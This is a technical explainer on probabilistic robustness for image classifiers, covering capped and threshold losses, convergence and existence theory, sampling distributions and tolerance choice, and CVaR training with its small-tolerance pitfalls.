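| Point | Label | Weight | ε-ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2/5 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1/5 | −0.2 to 1.8 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 2/5 | 1.3 to 3.3 |

The balls around 0.8 and 2.3 overlap between 1.3 and 1.8, so no classifier can be robust at both points. Not being robust at 0.8 adds less risk because that point has the smaller weight, so the lowest adversarial risk is 1/5. A classifier reaches it exactly when it gives label 1 to the whole ball around 2.3 and label 0 to the whole ball around 0.

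Now take the classifier that gives label 1 between 1.3 and 3.3 and label 0 everywhere else, and change its label at the single point 0.8 to 1. Under uniform noise, q is still 0 at the points 0 and 2.3. At 0.8, q is 0.25, because a quarter of the ball overlaps that interval. For every ρ up to 0.25, the capped risk is 1/5, which is the lowest possible. But an attacker can now move the input at 0 to 0.8 and get the wrong label, so the adversarial risk is 3/5.

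So this classifier is optimal for every small ρ, but it gets no closer to being adversarially optimal as ρ tends to zero. The change also raises its error rate on unperturbed inputs from zero to 1/5. The repaired loss doesn't prevent this, because the point at 0.8 already has a loss of 1 and mislabelling its center doesn't increase it. The change affects a set of positive probability, since a fifth of the data sits at that point.

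Bungert and colleagues restore convergence by adding one more condition. If a set inside the ball around x has probability zero under the noise, it must also have probability zero under the data distribution. They give a sampling distribution that satisfies this condition and the other three. It is an equal mixture of the uniform distribution on the ball and the data distribution restricted to the ball.

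The ball around 0 contains the data points 0 and 0.8, weighted 2 to 1. The mixed distribution therefore puts probability 1/3 on 0 and 1/6 on 0.8, and spreads the remaining 1/2 uniformly. The wrong label at 0.8 now gives the point at 0 a local error probability of 1/6. For any ρ up to 1/6, the classifier's capped risk is 3/5, the same as its adversarial risk, so it is no longer optimal.

By the theorem, if all four conditions hold and the minimizers of the capped risk converge to a classifier as ρ tends to zero, then that classifier is adversarially optimal, apart from its labels on a set that has probability zero under both the data and the noise. This holds for both the original and the repaired loss. It assumes that the limit is an ordinary classifier, which is not always the case. For example, classifiers whose labels alternate in thinner and thinner stripes converge to a mixture of the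 two labels.

If the data distribution has a density, uniform noise already satisfies the extra condition. A training set is finite, though, so it is closer to the three-point example. The problem then arises only if two training inputs are within ε of each other, which is probably rare for photographs at ε = 8/255, apart from near-duplicates. For an image with no such neighbor, the mixed distribution is half uniform noise and half the unperturbed image. This mixture would be easy to implement, but it changes the meaning of ρ. If the classifier labels the unperturbed image correctly, a tolerance of 0.01 under the mixture allows errors on 2% of the noisy images.

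### Does a best classifier exist?

Robey and colleagues found an explicit best linear classifier for two Gaussian classes, but they did not prove that a best classifier exists for general data. Bungert and colleagues' existence proof for the capped loss allows any data distribution and also covers any other loss that is a concave, non-decreasing function of q. It has four steps:

1. Take a sequence of classifiers whose risks approach the greatest lower bound.
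2. Allow soft classifiers, which output a number u(x) between 0 and 1 instead of a label. Some subsequence then converges to a soft classifier u, and the risk of u is no higher than the bound.
3. Turn u back into an ordinary, hard classifier by choosing a level t and giving label 1 wherever u(x) ≥ t.
4. Average the risks of these hard classifiers over all levels t from 0 to 1. For a concave loss, Jensen's inequality shows that this average is no higher than the risk of u. Since no hard classifier can go below the bound, almost every level must reach it.

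The threshold loss isn't concave, and step 4 can fail. In the example of ever thinner stripes, with ρ = 0.18, the limit has u = 1/2 throughout the overlap and a threshold loss of 0 at both points. But a hard classifier made from u at any level t gives the whole overlap to one label. One of the points then has q = 0.2, which exceeds the tolerance, so the risk is 0.5. Step 4 works for the capped loss, because the hard classifiers' risk of 0.5 is below the soft one's.

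A best hard classifier exists in this example, but *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) describes existence in the general case as unproved for both the original and the repaired threshold loss.

The gap matters less for practical models. Bungert and colleagues prove that a best soft classifier exists even with the threshold loss, as long as the set of available classifiers contains its own limits. Neural networks with continuous activation functions and bounded weights meet this condition. Without a bound on w, the network tanh(wx) can approach a step function that no finite w produces. The result also covers hard linear classifiers when the data and the noise have densities.

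### The other end of the range

Robey and colleagues present their framework as interpolating between average-case and worst-case robustness. At ρ = 0, it gives the essential supremum of the loss. They claim that ρ = 1/2 recovers the average case under symmetric noise, but this holds only if the losses themselves have equal mean and median.

With the 0-1 loss, an input with q = 0.3 is a counterexample. Its average loss is 0.3, but its threshold loss at ρ = 1/2 is 0 because fewer than half of the perturbations cause errors. If every input had q = 0.3, the average risk would be 30% and the probabilistic risk would be zero.

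For a linear classifier, ρ = 1/2 recovers the standard risk. If x is on the correct side of a flat boundary, less than half of its symmetric neighborhood is on the wrong side, so the threshold loss at ρ = 1/2 equals the ordinary 0-1 loss at x, except on the boundary itself. This is why the best linear classifier in Robey and colleagues' Gaussian example becomes the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest standard risk, at ρ = 1/2. For a curved boundary and two labels, ρ = 1/2 gives the standard risk of a different classifier, which takes a majority vote over the perturbations, much as randomized smoothing does.

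At ρ = 1, the capped loss equals q, the average loss. For the 0-1 loss, it also equals CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations, which is 1 if errors make up more than that fraction and q/ρ otherwise. The CVaR objective that Robey and colleagues use in training therefore does interpolate between the average and the worst case, as claimed, with the essential supremum as the worst case. Their threshold risk equals the average at ρ = 1 only because they define it that way.

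One can continue the formula past ρ = 1, where ρ is no longer a tolerance but just a parameter. For an input with q = 0.3:

| ρ | Threshold loss | Capped loss | Repaired capped loss if the label at x is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.03 | 1 |

If the classifier labels x correctly, the repaired capped loss equals the original capped loss. As ρ grows, the original capped risk shrinks to zero for every classifier, and Bungert and colleagues point out that it never becomes the standard risk at any ρ. Once ρ reaches 1, it is the average risk divided by ρ, so the best classifier stops changing. The repaired risk does converge to the standard risk, because misclassifying x still incurs the full loss while the loss from noise shrinks to zero. The repaired version therefore interpolates between adversarial training and ordinary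 training, while the original goes only as far as training with random noise.

### Shrinking the radius instead

A related limit keeps ρ fixed and lets ε tend to zero. For a fixed classifier with a smooth decision boundary, Bungert and colleagues show that the repaired risk minus the standard risk, divided by ε, converges to the size of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data there and by a factor that depends on ρ and the noise.

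For the threshold loss and uniform noise in a Euclidean ball, this factor is t/ε, where t is the distance in the flat-boundary table. In the dimension of CIFAR-10, it is 1 at ρ = 0 and 0.042 at ρ = 0.01. At small radii, a tolerance of 0.01 therefore penalizes the boundary about as much as an attacker with 4.2% of the radius would. The factor is zero at ρ = 1/2, so the penalty vanishes to leading order there. With the capped loss, the factor is slightly larger (about 0.048 at ρ = 0.01) and stays positive for every ρ.

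Morris and Murray extend the theory from fixed classifiers to optimal ones, using the repaired threshold loss with any fixed ρ below 1. They assume that the noise keeps its shape as ε shrinks, with a density bounded away from zero throughout the ball. They also assume that optimal classifiers exist and that the data densities are continuous and bounded. If the Bayes classifier is unique, the optimal classifiers then converge to it within any bounded region as ε shrinks. Convergence is in Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from a point in either classifier's label-1 region to the other's. This rules out isolated regions of wrong labels far from the true boundary, except on sets of probability zero, which sampling the noise can't reveal.

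Their bound on this distance is of order ε^(1/(d+2)), under a further condition on how the densities cross at the boundary. With d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that is 0.999, which is too large to constrain the distance in practice. They expect the true order to be ε. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves bounds of order √ε or ε, depending on how smooth the Bayes boundary is, but only for the worst-case adversary.

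Morris and Murray's argument does not carry over to the capped loss, because it treats each input as either open to attack or not, and the capped loss takes values in between. Minimizers of the capped loss are known to exist, but nobody has proved that they converge in this sense as ε shrinks. That convergence has been proved for the threshold loss, but without a general proof that the minimizers exist.

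## Choosing the sampling distribution and the tolerance

A tolerance of ρ = 0.01 allows errors on 1% of the sampling distribution, so its meaning depends on which distribution is chosen. Suppose a classifier reads photographed documents and errs whenever the page is rotated by more than 9 degrees in either direction. If the angle is uniform between −10 and 10 degrees, the local error probability q is 10%. If the angle is instead the sum of a camera misalignment and a page misalignment, independent and each uniform between −5 and 5 degrees, large angles are rarer. Then q is 1%, and the same classifier just meets the tolerance.

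### What the overall error rate can be

The tolerated fraction of perturbations (ρ) and the fraction of inputs that meet this tolerance (ProbAcc) only loosely determine how often the classifier errs. If ProbAcc(ρ) is P over all inputs, the inequalities that link ProbAcc to the average put the overall error rate under sampled noise between (1 − P) × ρ and (1 − P) + P × ρ.

A ProbAcc(0.01) of 90% is compatible with an overall error rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 10.9%. The rate is lowest when the inputs that pass have q = 0 and the other 10% have q barely above 0.01. It is highest when every input that passes has q = 0.01 and the rest have q = 1, which gives 0.9% + 10% = 10.9%. A stricter tolerance narrows this range only slightly. With ρ = 0.0001 and the same 90%, the range is 0.001% to 10.01%, because the upper end depends almost entirely on the inputs that fail.

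The standard ResNet-18 in PRBench has almost the same ProbAcc(0.01), and its average error rate of 2.36% is nearer the low end of the range. Someone who reports ProbAcc should therefore also report the average error rate.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* gives a medical example where the two levels conflict. One network resists every perturbation on 80% of scans but often errs under noise on the other 20%. Another labels 95% of random perturbations correctly overall. The paper ranks the second network higher, which makes sense if the first errs on more than 25% of the perturbations of those remaining scans, because its overall error rate then exceeds the second network's 5% (20% × 25% = 5%).

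Neither fraction is a share of operating time. Suppose a camera pointed at an input with q = 0.01 takes 30 frames a second, each with fresh noise. The classifier will give a wrong label about once every 3.3 seconds. If the disturbance is instead dirt on the lens, a single draw lasts for hours, and the label stays right or wrong until someone cleans the lens. A failure rate also depends on how often each kind of input occurs, which software reliability engineers call the operational profile. Zhao describes work that divides the input space into parts and estimates this profile from data.

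### Uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise

Most experiments use uniform noise, usually because it is simple. To see how much the choice matters, Zhang and colleagues tested five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of noise. They trained the networks on clean images, on images with one of the three kinds of noise, or on PGD attacks, with a training radius of 8/255. The table gives the average percentage of noisy copies that each network labelled correctly, counting only images that it labelled correctly without noise.

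| Training | Clean accuracy | Uniform, ε = 0.08 | Gaussian, ε = 0.08 | Laplace, ε = 0.08 | Uniform, ε = 0.12 | Gaussian, ε = 0.12 | Laplace, ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.85 | 76.19 | 61.88 | 60.98 | 47.07 | 30.60 | 29.79 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 90.92 | 82.46 | 81.85 | 70.48 | 49.32 | 48.09 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32 | 96.22 | 92.23 | 91.91 | 85.32 | 70.46 | 69.42 |
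| Laplace noise | 93.61 | 96.32 | 92.09 | 91.78 | 84.40 | 66.42 | 65.16 |
| PGD attacks | 83.83 | 97.89 | 96.68 | 96.59 | 94.85 | 91.54 | 91.29 |

Every network scores highest under uniform noise, by as much as 22 percentage points. At a radius of 0.03, close to the training radius, the choice of distribution matters much less, and every score is between 96.0% and 99.7%.

The difference seems to come almost entirely from the size of the noise. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.58ε in each pixel value. If the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of ε before the software clips it to the range from −ε to ε, 0.72ε remains after clipping. For Laplace noise with scale ε, the figure is 0.73ε. Uniform noise at radius 0.10 should then be about as strong as the other two at radius 0.08, and the scores match closely:

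| | Uniform, ε = 0.10 | Gaussian, ε = 0.08 | Laplace, ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation per value | 0.0577 | 0.0575 | 0.0582 |
| Trained on clean images | 61.65 | 61.88 | 60.98 |
| Trained on uniform noise | 82.32 | 82.46 | 81.85 |
| Trained on PGD attacks | 96.59 | 96.68 | 96.59 |

This is expected near a flat decision boundary, where the noise changes the score by a sum of thousands of small independent amounts. Such a sum is nearly Gaussian whatever the distribution of each amount, so only the variance matters. When the noise is independent in each pixel, the standard deviation is therefore more informative than the radius or the type of distribution.

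Noise size probably also explains an odd result in the first table. On uniform noise at radius 0.12, the network trained on Gaussian noise scores 85.32%, while the one trained on uniform noise scores 70.48%. By the same calculation, the Gaussian training noise was about 24% larger than the uniform training noise.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* reports similar transfer on MNIST. A small network trained with Cauchy noise, which has very heavy tails, performed decently under uniform noise at radii up to 0.7. The paper concludes that one doesn't need to know the exact distribution. It recommends a distribution that puts some probability on every perturbation of concern, such as a heavy-tailed one for large perturbations, or random rotations if the label shouldn't depend on the angle.

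Its CIFAR-10 results show how much accuracy is lost when the training noise is the wrong size. A network trained with uniform noise at radius 0.157 (on rescaled pixel values, where this is about 8/255) had 92.4% accuracy under noise of that radius and 76.0% at radius 0.5. A network trained at radius 0.5 had 88.1% accuracy at radius 0.157 and 89.9% at radius 0.5. Training with too much noise therefore lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, while training with too little lowered it by 13.9. If the size is uncertain, these figures favor erring on the large side.

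This reassurance covers only noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* tested another ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radius 16/255. The network scored 97.21% under uniform noise, 95.28% under Gaussian noise and 95.13% under Laplace noise, but it kept only 73.65% of its clean accuracy under the mildest level of motion blur. Comparing results across the three kinds of noise would not have revealed this weakness.

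### When the distribution is unknown

The same paper proposes to stop guessing the distribution and search for an unfavorable one. For an input x with label y, non-parametric probabilistic robustness is

NPPR(x, y) = the lowest value, over distributions ω in a set 𝒫, of Pr over δ∼ω [ h(x + δ) = y ]

Here 𝒫 contains every distribution that the tester considers possible, each confined to the perturbation set. The overall score is the average over inputs and uses no tolerance. A tester could add a tolerance ρ by requiring the error probability to be at most ρ under every distribution in 𝒫.

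Searching all distributions is impossible, so the method searches Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted combinations of K bell-shaped components:

1. Freeze the classifier and select the training images that it labels correctly.
2. Let a small network output the weights, means and covariances of a mixture with 3, 7 or 12 components. The mixture lives in a space of 128 or 256 dimensions, because a full covariance matrix over all pixels would be too large.
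3. Draw 32 samples per image, enlarge them to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, and squash every value into the range from −ε to ε.
4. Adjust the small network to reduce the correct label's lead over the strongest wrong label. Because picking a component at random has no gradient, training uses a weighted blend of the components, which gradually sharpens into a single choice.
5. After 50 passes through the data, draw new perturbations for the correctly classified test images and count the correct labels.

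The mixture can be the same for every image, or it can depend on the label, on the image, or on both. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven components, the percentages of correct labels were:

| Perturbations | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71 | 99.30 | 97.26 |
| Learned, same for every image | 97.51 | 91.10 | 73.25 |
| Learned, depends on the label | 95.57 | 86.51 | 64.88 |
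| Learned, depends on the image | 98.67 | 95.01 | 84.17 |
| Learned, depends on both | 96.77 | 90.98 | 76.27 |
| PGD attack | 34.91 | 6.33 | 0.05 |

In the main experiment, the learned noise was harder than all three standard kinds for all 12 combinations of network and dataset. The largest gaps were on Tiny ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 scored 95.17% under uniform noise and 53.20% under learned noise.

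The paper calls these estimates conservative, which is true only in comparison with the standard kinds of noise. They are not lower bounds on robustness, because the search covers only some of the distributions in 𝒫 and its result can only be at or above the true minimum, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. The table also contains evidence that the search stopped before reaching the minimum. Image-dependent distributions include those shared by all images, so their true minimum can't be higher. At 16/255, however, the image-dependent search found 84.17% and the shared one found 73.25%.

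Other choices in the search matter just as much. Without the interpolation step, the label-dependent search reached 36.92% instead of 64.88%. The main experiments keep interpolation because training without it is unstable and takes a lot of computation. In a separate test on a small set of images, the score with three components was 39% after 100 passes and 25% after 500, so 50 passes may well be too few. The method is useful as a stress test, but a manufacturer couldn't cite 76% as the minimum robustness to expect under unknown noise.

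The estimate also doesn't cover changes outside the perturbation set. Motion blur can change pixels near an edge by far more than 16/255. Under mild blur, three of the four CIFAR-10 networks kept a smaller share of their clean accuracy than the learned estimate. A ResNet-50 kept 76.45%, compared with an estimate of 86.84%.

#### Why 𝒫 needs limits

If 𝒫 contains every distribution on the perturbation set, it includes those that put all their probability on a single perturbation. If an adversarial example exists, the distribution concentrated on it gives a score of 0; otherwise every distribution gives a score of 1. The measure therefore equals worst-case robustness, as *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* proves. For any smaller 𝒫, the measure is between worst-case robustness and the score under any single distribution in 𝒫.

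Allowing only continuous distributions hardly changes this, because a continuous distribution can still put all its probability in the small region of errors that usually surrounds an adversarial example. The tester therefore needs to limit how concentrated the distribution can be.

One such limit is to let 𝒫 contain every distribution whose density is at most c times that of uniform noise. The worst of them puts as much probability as it can on the errors, so its error probability is min(c × q, 1), where q is the error probability under uniform noise. With c = 100, meeting a tolerance of 0.01 against all of them is therefore the same as meeting a tolerance of 0.0001 under uniform noise. With c = 1/ρ, the formula is the capped loss, so that loss is also the highest error rate under any distribution whose density is at most 1/ρ times that of the reference.

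This protects against very little in high dimensions. With 3,072 pixel values, shrinking the radius of uniform noise by 0.2% multiplies its density by more than 400, so c = 100 doesn't cover that change. Limits based on physical knowledge, such as the range of blur lengths a moving camera can produce, are likely to be more useful.

### Accepted failure rates

The best reason to choose a particular ρ is that the application can accept that fraction of errors. Safety engineers use explicit limits on failures. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets them for four Safety Integrity Levels. A function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail on fewer than 1 in 10 demands at the lowest level and fewer than 1 in 10,000 at the highest. For functions in continuous use, the limits range from 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour at the lowest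 level to 10^-8 at the highest.

A tester can't use one of these numbers directly as ρ. They apply to a complete safety function, and Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups, fail-safes and human oversight. A failure rate per demand also corresponds to the average of q over the whole operational profile, including inputs that fail the tolerance. A ResNet-18 with 94.85% clean accuracy mislabels about 5% of images without any noise, so no choice of ρ can bring its error rate below 1 in 10,000.

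The hourly limits are even harder to meet. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so if one wrong label could cause a dangerous failure, even the most lenient hourly limit would require an average q below 10^-10.

A better approach is to choose ρ by working out how many errors the rest of the system can tolerate. Suppose a vehicle acts on the majority label from five frames. If q = 0.01 and the noise in each frame is independent, the chance that at least three labels are wrong is about 10^-5. An engineer who needs that rate for each object could justify ρ = 0.01. But if all five frames share the same disturbance, such as glare, voting doesn't reduce the error rate below 0.01.

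Published tolerances rarely come with a calculation like this. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, cite acceptable values from 1% to 50%. The 50% comes from randomized smoothing, which relies on a majority vote, so it isn't a precedent for accepting a classifier that is wrong half the time. They also note that aviation certification allows a small nonzero probability of safety violations. This supports a nonzero tolerance, but not the specific value of 0.1, the default they take from Robey and colleagues. PRBench's evaluation settings list tolerances of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 without a reason for any of them.

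### Test budgets and cross-validation

The available computing power can also determine ρ, because under the zero-failure rule a tester needs about 3/ρ error-free draws for 95% confidence. With the 100 draws per image in PRBench, a tester can't support a tolerance below about 3%. That limit is no reason to think 3% is safe. If it were, testers with less computing power could apply an easier standard.

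Cross-validation means training with several values of a setting and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. It is a reasonable way to choose the ρ used during training, provided every candidate is evaluated with the same final test. It can't be used to choose the ρ in the robustness claim, because ProbAcc never falls as the tolerance rises, and picking the highest score would always mean picking the loosest tolerance.

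### The ceiling set by Bayes error

A strict tolerance might also be unattainable. If 70% of the animals that produce a blurry image are dogs and 30% are cats, the best possible classifier answers "dog" and is wrong 30% of the time. The average of such unavoidable errors is the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun point to CIFAR-10H, a relabelled version of the CIFAR-10 test set, in which people were uncertain about more than a third of the images.

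Robustness can add to the unavoidable error, since an input has to share its label with most of its neighbors. Zhang and Sun count a prediction as accurate if the label is correct and at most a fraction ρ of the neighbors get a different one. They prove that, under uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball, the share of accurate predictions can't exceed the best possible worst-case accuracy at a smaller radius,

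r = ε × ( 1 − (2ρ)^(1/d) )

where d is the number of input values. The reason is easiest to see with two inputs that have different labels and both pass. Any point that lies in both perturbation sets is an error for at least one of them, so the overlap can be at most 2ρ of each set. For a given ℓ∞ distance s, the overlap is smallest when the inputs differ by s in every value, and it is then (1 − s/(2ε))^d of each set. The inputs must therefore be at least 2r apart. Boxes of radius r around them don't overlap, so some classifier could be correct throughout both boxes.

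In their own proof, Zhang and Sun instead argue that an optimal classifier gives each input the most common label among its neighbors, and that every input that passes is then safe from attack within a smaller neighborhood. This can't hold for every optimal classifier, because changing the label of a single point where there are no data leaves the accuracy the same but creates an adversarial example for any input nearby. The ceiling still holds because the overlap argument doesn't need that step.

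At ρ = 0.1, majority voting over 100 noisy copies improved all 12 tested classifiers by between 0.1 and 5.3 percentage points.

They also prove that the ceiling never falls as ρ rises, and that it always lies between the ceilings for worst-case accuracy and clean accuracy. For three of their datasets, they estimated these ceilings:

| Dataset | Radius ε | Worst case | ρ = 0.1 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
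| Moons (two-dimensional points) | 0.15 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 91.5% |
| FashionMNIST (images of clothing) | 0.1 | 75.0% | 91.1% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.5% | 90.8% | 94.8% |

As ρ increased from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy ceiling rose quickly at small tolerances and was almost flat by 0.4. The paper concludes that giving up a little worst-case robustness makes much higher accuracy possible.

But the CIFAR-10 numbers can't be hard limits. In PRBench, the network trained on uniform noise has a clean accuracy of 94.17% and a ProbAcc(0.1) of 97.78% among correctly classified images. Multiplying these gives 92.1% under Zhang and Sun's definition. This exceeds their ceiling of 90.8%, even though the radius in PRBench is four times as large. With 10,000 test images, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the ceiling was calculated from an estimate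 of how much the classes overlap. That estimate probably treats some images as ambiguous even though networks can predict their benchmark labels.

The formula also suggests that the ceiling should barely depend on ρ for images:

| ρ | r for Moons, d = 2 | r for CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55ε | 0.0005ε |
| 0.01 | 0.86ε | 0.0013ε |
| 10^-6 | 0.999ε | 0.0043ε |

With ε = 2/255, even the last value for CIFAR-10 is less than a hundredth of a brightness step. A classifier that resists such tiny changes should have almost the same maximum accuracy as one that only has to be right on clean images. This is hard to reconcile with the four-point gap that Zhang and Sun report at ρ = 0.1, which is another reason to doubt the estimate. Bayes error can be an argument against a very small ρ in two dimensions, but it gives little reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.001 for photographs.

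### When someone selects the perturbation

Every reason for choosing a particular ρ assumes that perturbations are random. The weakest kind of attacker fits this assumption, since it tries random noise until something works. If the noise comes from the sampling distribution, each attempt on an input that meets the tolerance succeeds with probability at most ρ. When that probability is 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 299. A system that locks after three attempts keeps that chance below 3%, so a limit on attempts may matter more against this attacker than a smaller ρ.

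The same thing happens without malice when people retry. A customer whose photo of a document is rejected will keep taking new ones until the classifier accepts one. The accepted photo is then a selected perturbation, and the chance that the classifier wrongly accepts an invalid document grows with every attempt.

An attacker who can compute gradients doesn't need many attempts. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, the CIFAR-10 network trained with uniform noise at radius 0.157 labelled 92.4% of test images correctly under that noise, but only 0.2% under a seven-step PGD attack of the same radius. A smaller ρ would not have fixed this. For a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, ρ would have to be far too small to test by sampling before it usefully limited the attacker. A different distribution would not fix it either, because the attacker can pick a new perturbation after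 seeing the classifier. If this kind of attack is possible, the robustness claim has to cover the worst case, for example through formal verification or a smoothed classifier with a certified radius.

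## Training a classifier for a given tolerance

The threshold loss is flat on both sides of its jump at ρ, so it has no useful gradient for training to follow. Estimating the local error probability q from a sample doesn't help, because a tiny change in the network's parameters usually changes no predicted labels, so the error count stays the same.

The ρ-essential supremum of the cross-entropy loss has a gradient, but in a finite sample it comes from the single perturbation at the quantile. The ρ-essential supremum can also have several separate minima even when the loss for each perturbation has only one. Suppose a model has one parameter w, and two equally likely perturbations produce losses of |w − 1| and |w + 1|. With ρ = 1/2, the ρ-essential supremum discards the larger loss and equals the smaller one, which is zero at w = 1 and w = −1 and rises between them. The larger loss is 1 +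 |w|, which is convex and has a single minimum at w = 0.

### Conditional value at risk

Robey and colleagues therefore train on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. They compute it by minimizing over a cutoff α (which has nothing to do with the α of a statistical test):

CVaR = min over α of { α + (1/ρ) · E_δ∼r[ max(ℓ(h(x + δ), y) − α, 0) ] }

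A small increase in α raises the first term by the same amount. It lowers the second term by Pr(ℓ > α)/ρ times that amount, because it reduces the excess of every loss above α. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction ρ of the losses are above α, and stops falling when α reaches the ρ-essential supremum. At that point, the formula adds the average excess to the cutoff, which gives the average of the worst losses. Since the excess can't be negative, CVaR is never below the ρ-essential supremum. Robey and colleagues cite a proof that CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the ρ-essential supremum.

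For the ten cross-entropy losses used earlier to illustrate the ρ-essential supremum (0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.90, 2.40 and 6.10), the two measures are far apart:

| ρ | ρ-essential supremum | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 6.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 4.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 3.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 2.03 |

If the largest loss were 600 instead of 6.10, CVaR at ρ = 0.2 would rise to 301.2, while the ρ-essential supremum would stay at 0.90. Training on CVaR therefore concentrates on the perturbations that the tolerance allows the classifier to get wrong, but when an input fails, those losses have to come down.

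With the 0-1 loss, CVaR equals the capped loss, min(q/ρ, 1). Bungert and colleagues prove this from the formula for CVaR as the minimum over α of a piecewise linear function. This function equals q/ρ at α = 0 and 1 at α = 1, and the smaller of the two is its minimum. Their existence and convergence results for the capped loss therefore also apply to CVaR with the 0-1 loss.

In practice, training uses cross-entropy, which is at least ln 2 (about 0.69) at every error. If the CVaR of an input is below ln 2, so is its ρ-essential supremum, and the input meets the tolerance. An input can also meet the tolerance with a higher CVaR. With two labels, the ten losses above meet a tolerance of 0.3, although their CVaR is 3.13.

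Sources index CVaR in opposite ways. Robey and colleagues use 1 − ρ as the subscript, so their CVaR₀.₉₅ averages the worst 5% of losses. Bungert and colleagues use the tolerance ρ, so they write the same quantity as CVaR₀.₀₅. The code that both groups share calls the tolerance "beta". Confusing the two conventions changes the objective a lot. For the ten losses, the average of the worst 20% is 4.25, but the average of the worst 80% is 1.31.

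### Robey and colleagues' algorithm

The algorithm keeps a separate cutoff α for each image and alternates between updating the cutoffs and updating the network's parameters θ. For each batch of training images:

1. Draw M perturbations of each image from the sampling distribution and compute their losses.
2. For each image, compute the slope g = 1 − (number of losses at or above α) / (ρM).
3. Replace α with α − η·g, where η is a step size. The cutoff rises if more than ρM losses reach it and falls if fewer do.
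4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until they have run T times, with new perturbations each time.
5. For each image, add up the excess losses max(ℓ − α, 0) and divide by ρM. Average the results over the batch.
6. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to θ, and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.

For example, suppose one image has M = 5, ρ = 0.4, η = 1 and a current cutoff α of 0.4, and its sampled losses are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1.2 and 2.0. Since ρM = 2, the worst fraction contains two losses. Three losses are at or above the cutoff, so the slope is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5 and α rises to 0.9. If the next draw produced the same losses, α would stay at 0.9, because exactly two losses are above it.

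The excess losses are then 0.3 and 1.1. Their sum divided by ρM is 0.7, and adding α gives 1.6, the average of the two worst losses. The update to θ uses the average gradient of these two losses, and the other three perturbations do not affect it.

Robey and colleagues used η = 1 and M = 20, the largest of the sample counts they tried (1, 2, 5, 10 and 20). They found that more samples made the network more robust. They also tried up to 20 updates of the cutoff per batch and saw little gain beyond 10. With T = 10, the algorithm as written evaluates 200 perturbed copies of each image for a single update of θ. Robey and colleagues describe the method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in PRBench, Zhang and colleagues measured 61 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 for this method and 30 for adversarial training with PGD.

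### When ρM is below 1

With M = 20 and ρ = 0.01, ρM is 0.2, so the worst 1% of the sample is a fifth of one loss. If any loss is above α, the slope is at most 1 − 1/0.2 = −4, so raising α lowers the total. The minimum is therefore at the largest sampled loss, and the CVaR of the sample equals that loss. This holds for every ρ up to 1/M, which is 0.05 here. In the five-loss example, the CVaR is 2.0 whether ρ is 0.2, 0.01 or one in a million.

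With the 0-1 loss, the largest of 20 sampled losses is 1 if the sample contains any error, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)^20. The table compares this average with the loss that training is supposed to minimize:

| q | Capped loss, ρ = 0.01 | Capped loss, ρ = 0.05 | Average largest loss in 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
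| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

With 20 samples per image, training for a tolerance of 0.01 is a slightly weaker version of training for 0.05. It takes 100 samples per image for the worst 1% to contain one loss, and 500 to average over five.

The actual algorithm takes only a few steps towards the exact minimum, so lowering ρ does change its behavior, but not in the intended way. With ρ = 0.01, M = 20 and η = 1, each loss at or above the cutoff raises α by 5 and every step also lowers it by 1, so two such losses in one step raise α by 9. A cross-entropy of 9 means that the network gives the correct label a probability of about 1 in 8,000, so the new cutoff will usually be above every sampled loss. The image then contributes no gradient until α has come back down, one unit per step. When some losses are above α, dividing by ρM multiplies their gradients by 5, so training can easily alternate between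 zero and exaggerated gradients.

Bungert and colleagues reduced the cutoff's step size to 0.1 for MNIST at ρ = 0.01, but they kept M at 20 for every tolerance. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with Robey and colleagues' method at four tolerances, with these results (averages of three runs):

| ρ during training | Clean accuracy | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.73% | 69.96% |
| 0.1 | 88.28% | 78.28% |
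| 0.3 | 89.97% | 80.87% |
| 0.5 | 90.74% | 81.57% |

The networks trained for a tolerance of 0.01 did worst at that tolerance, more than 8 percentage points behind the next-worst networks and more than 11 behind the best. Bungert and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms are limited when ρ is very small.

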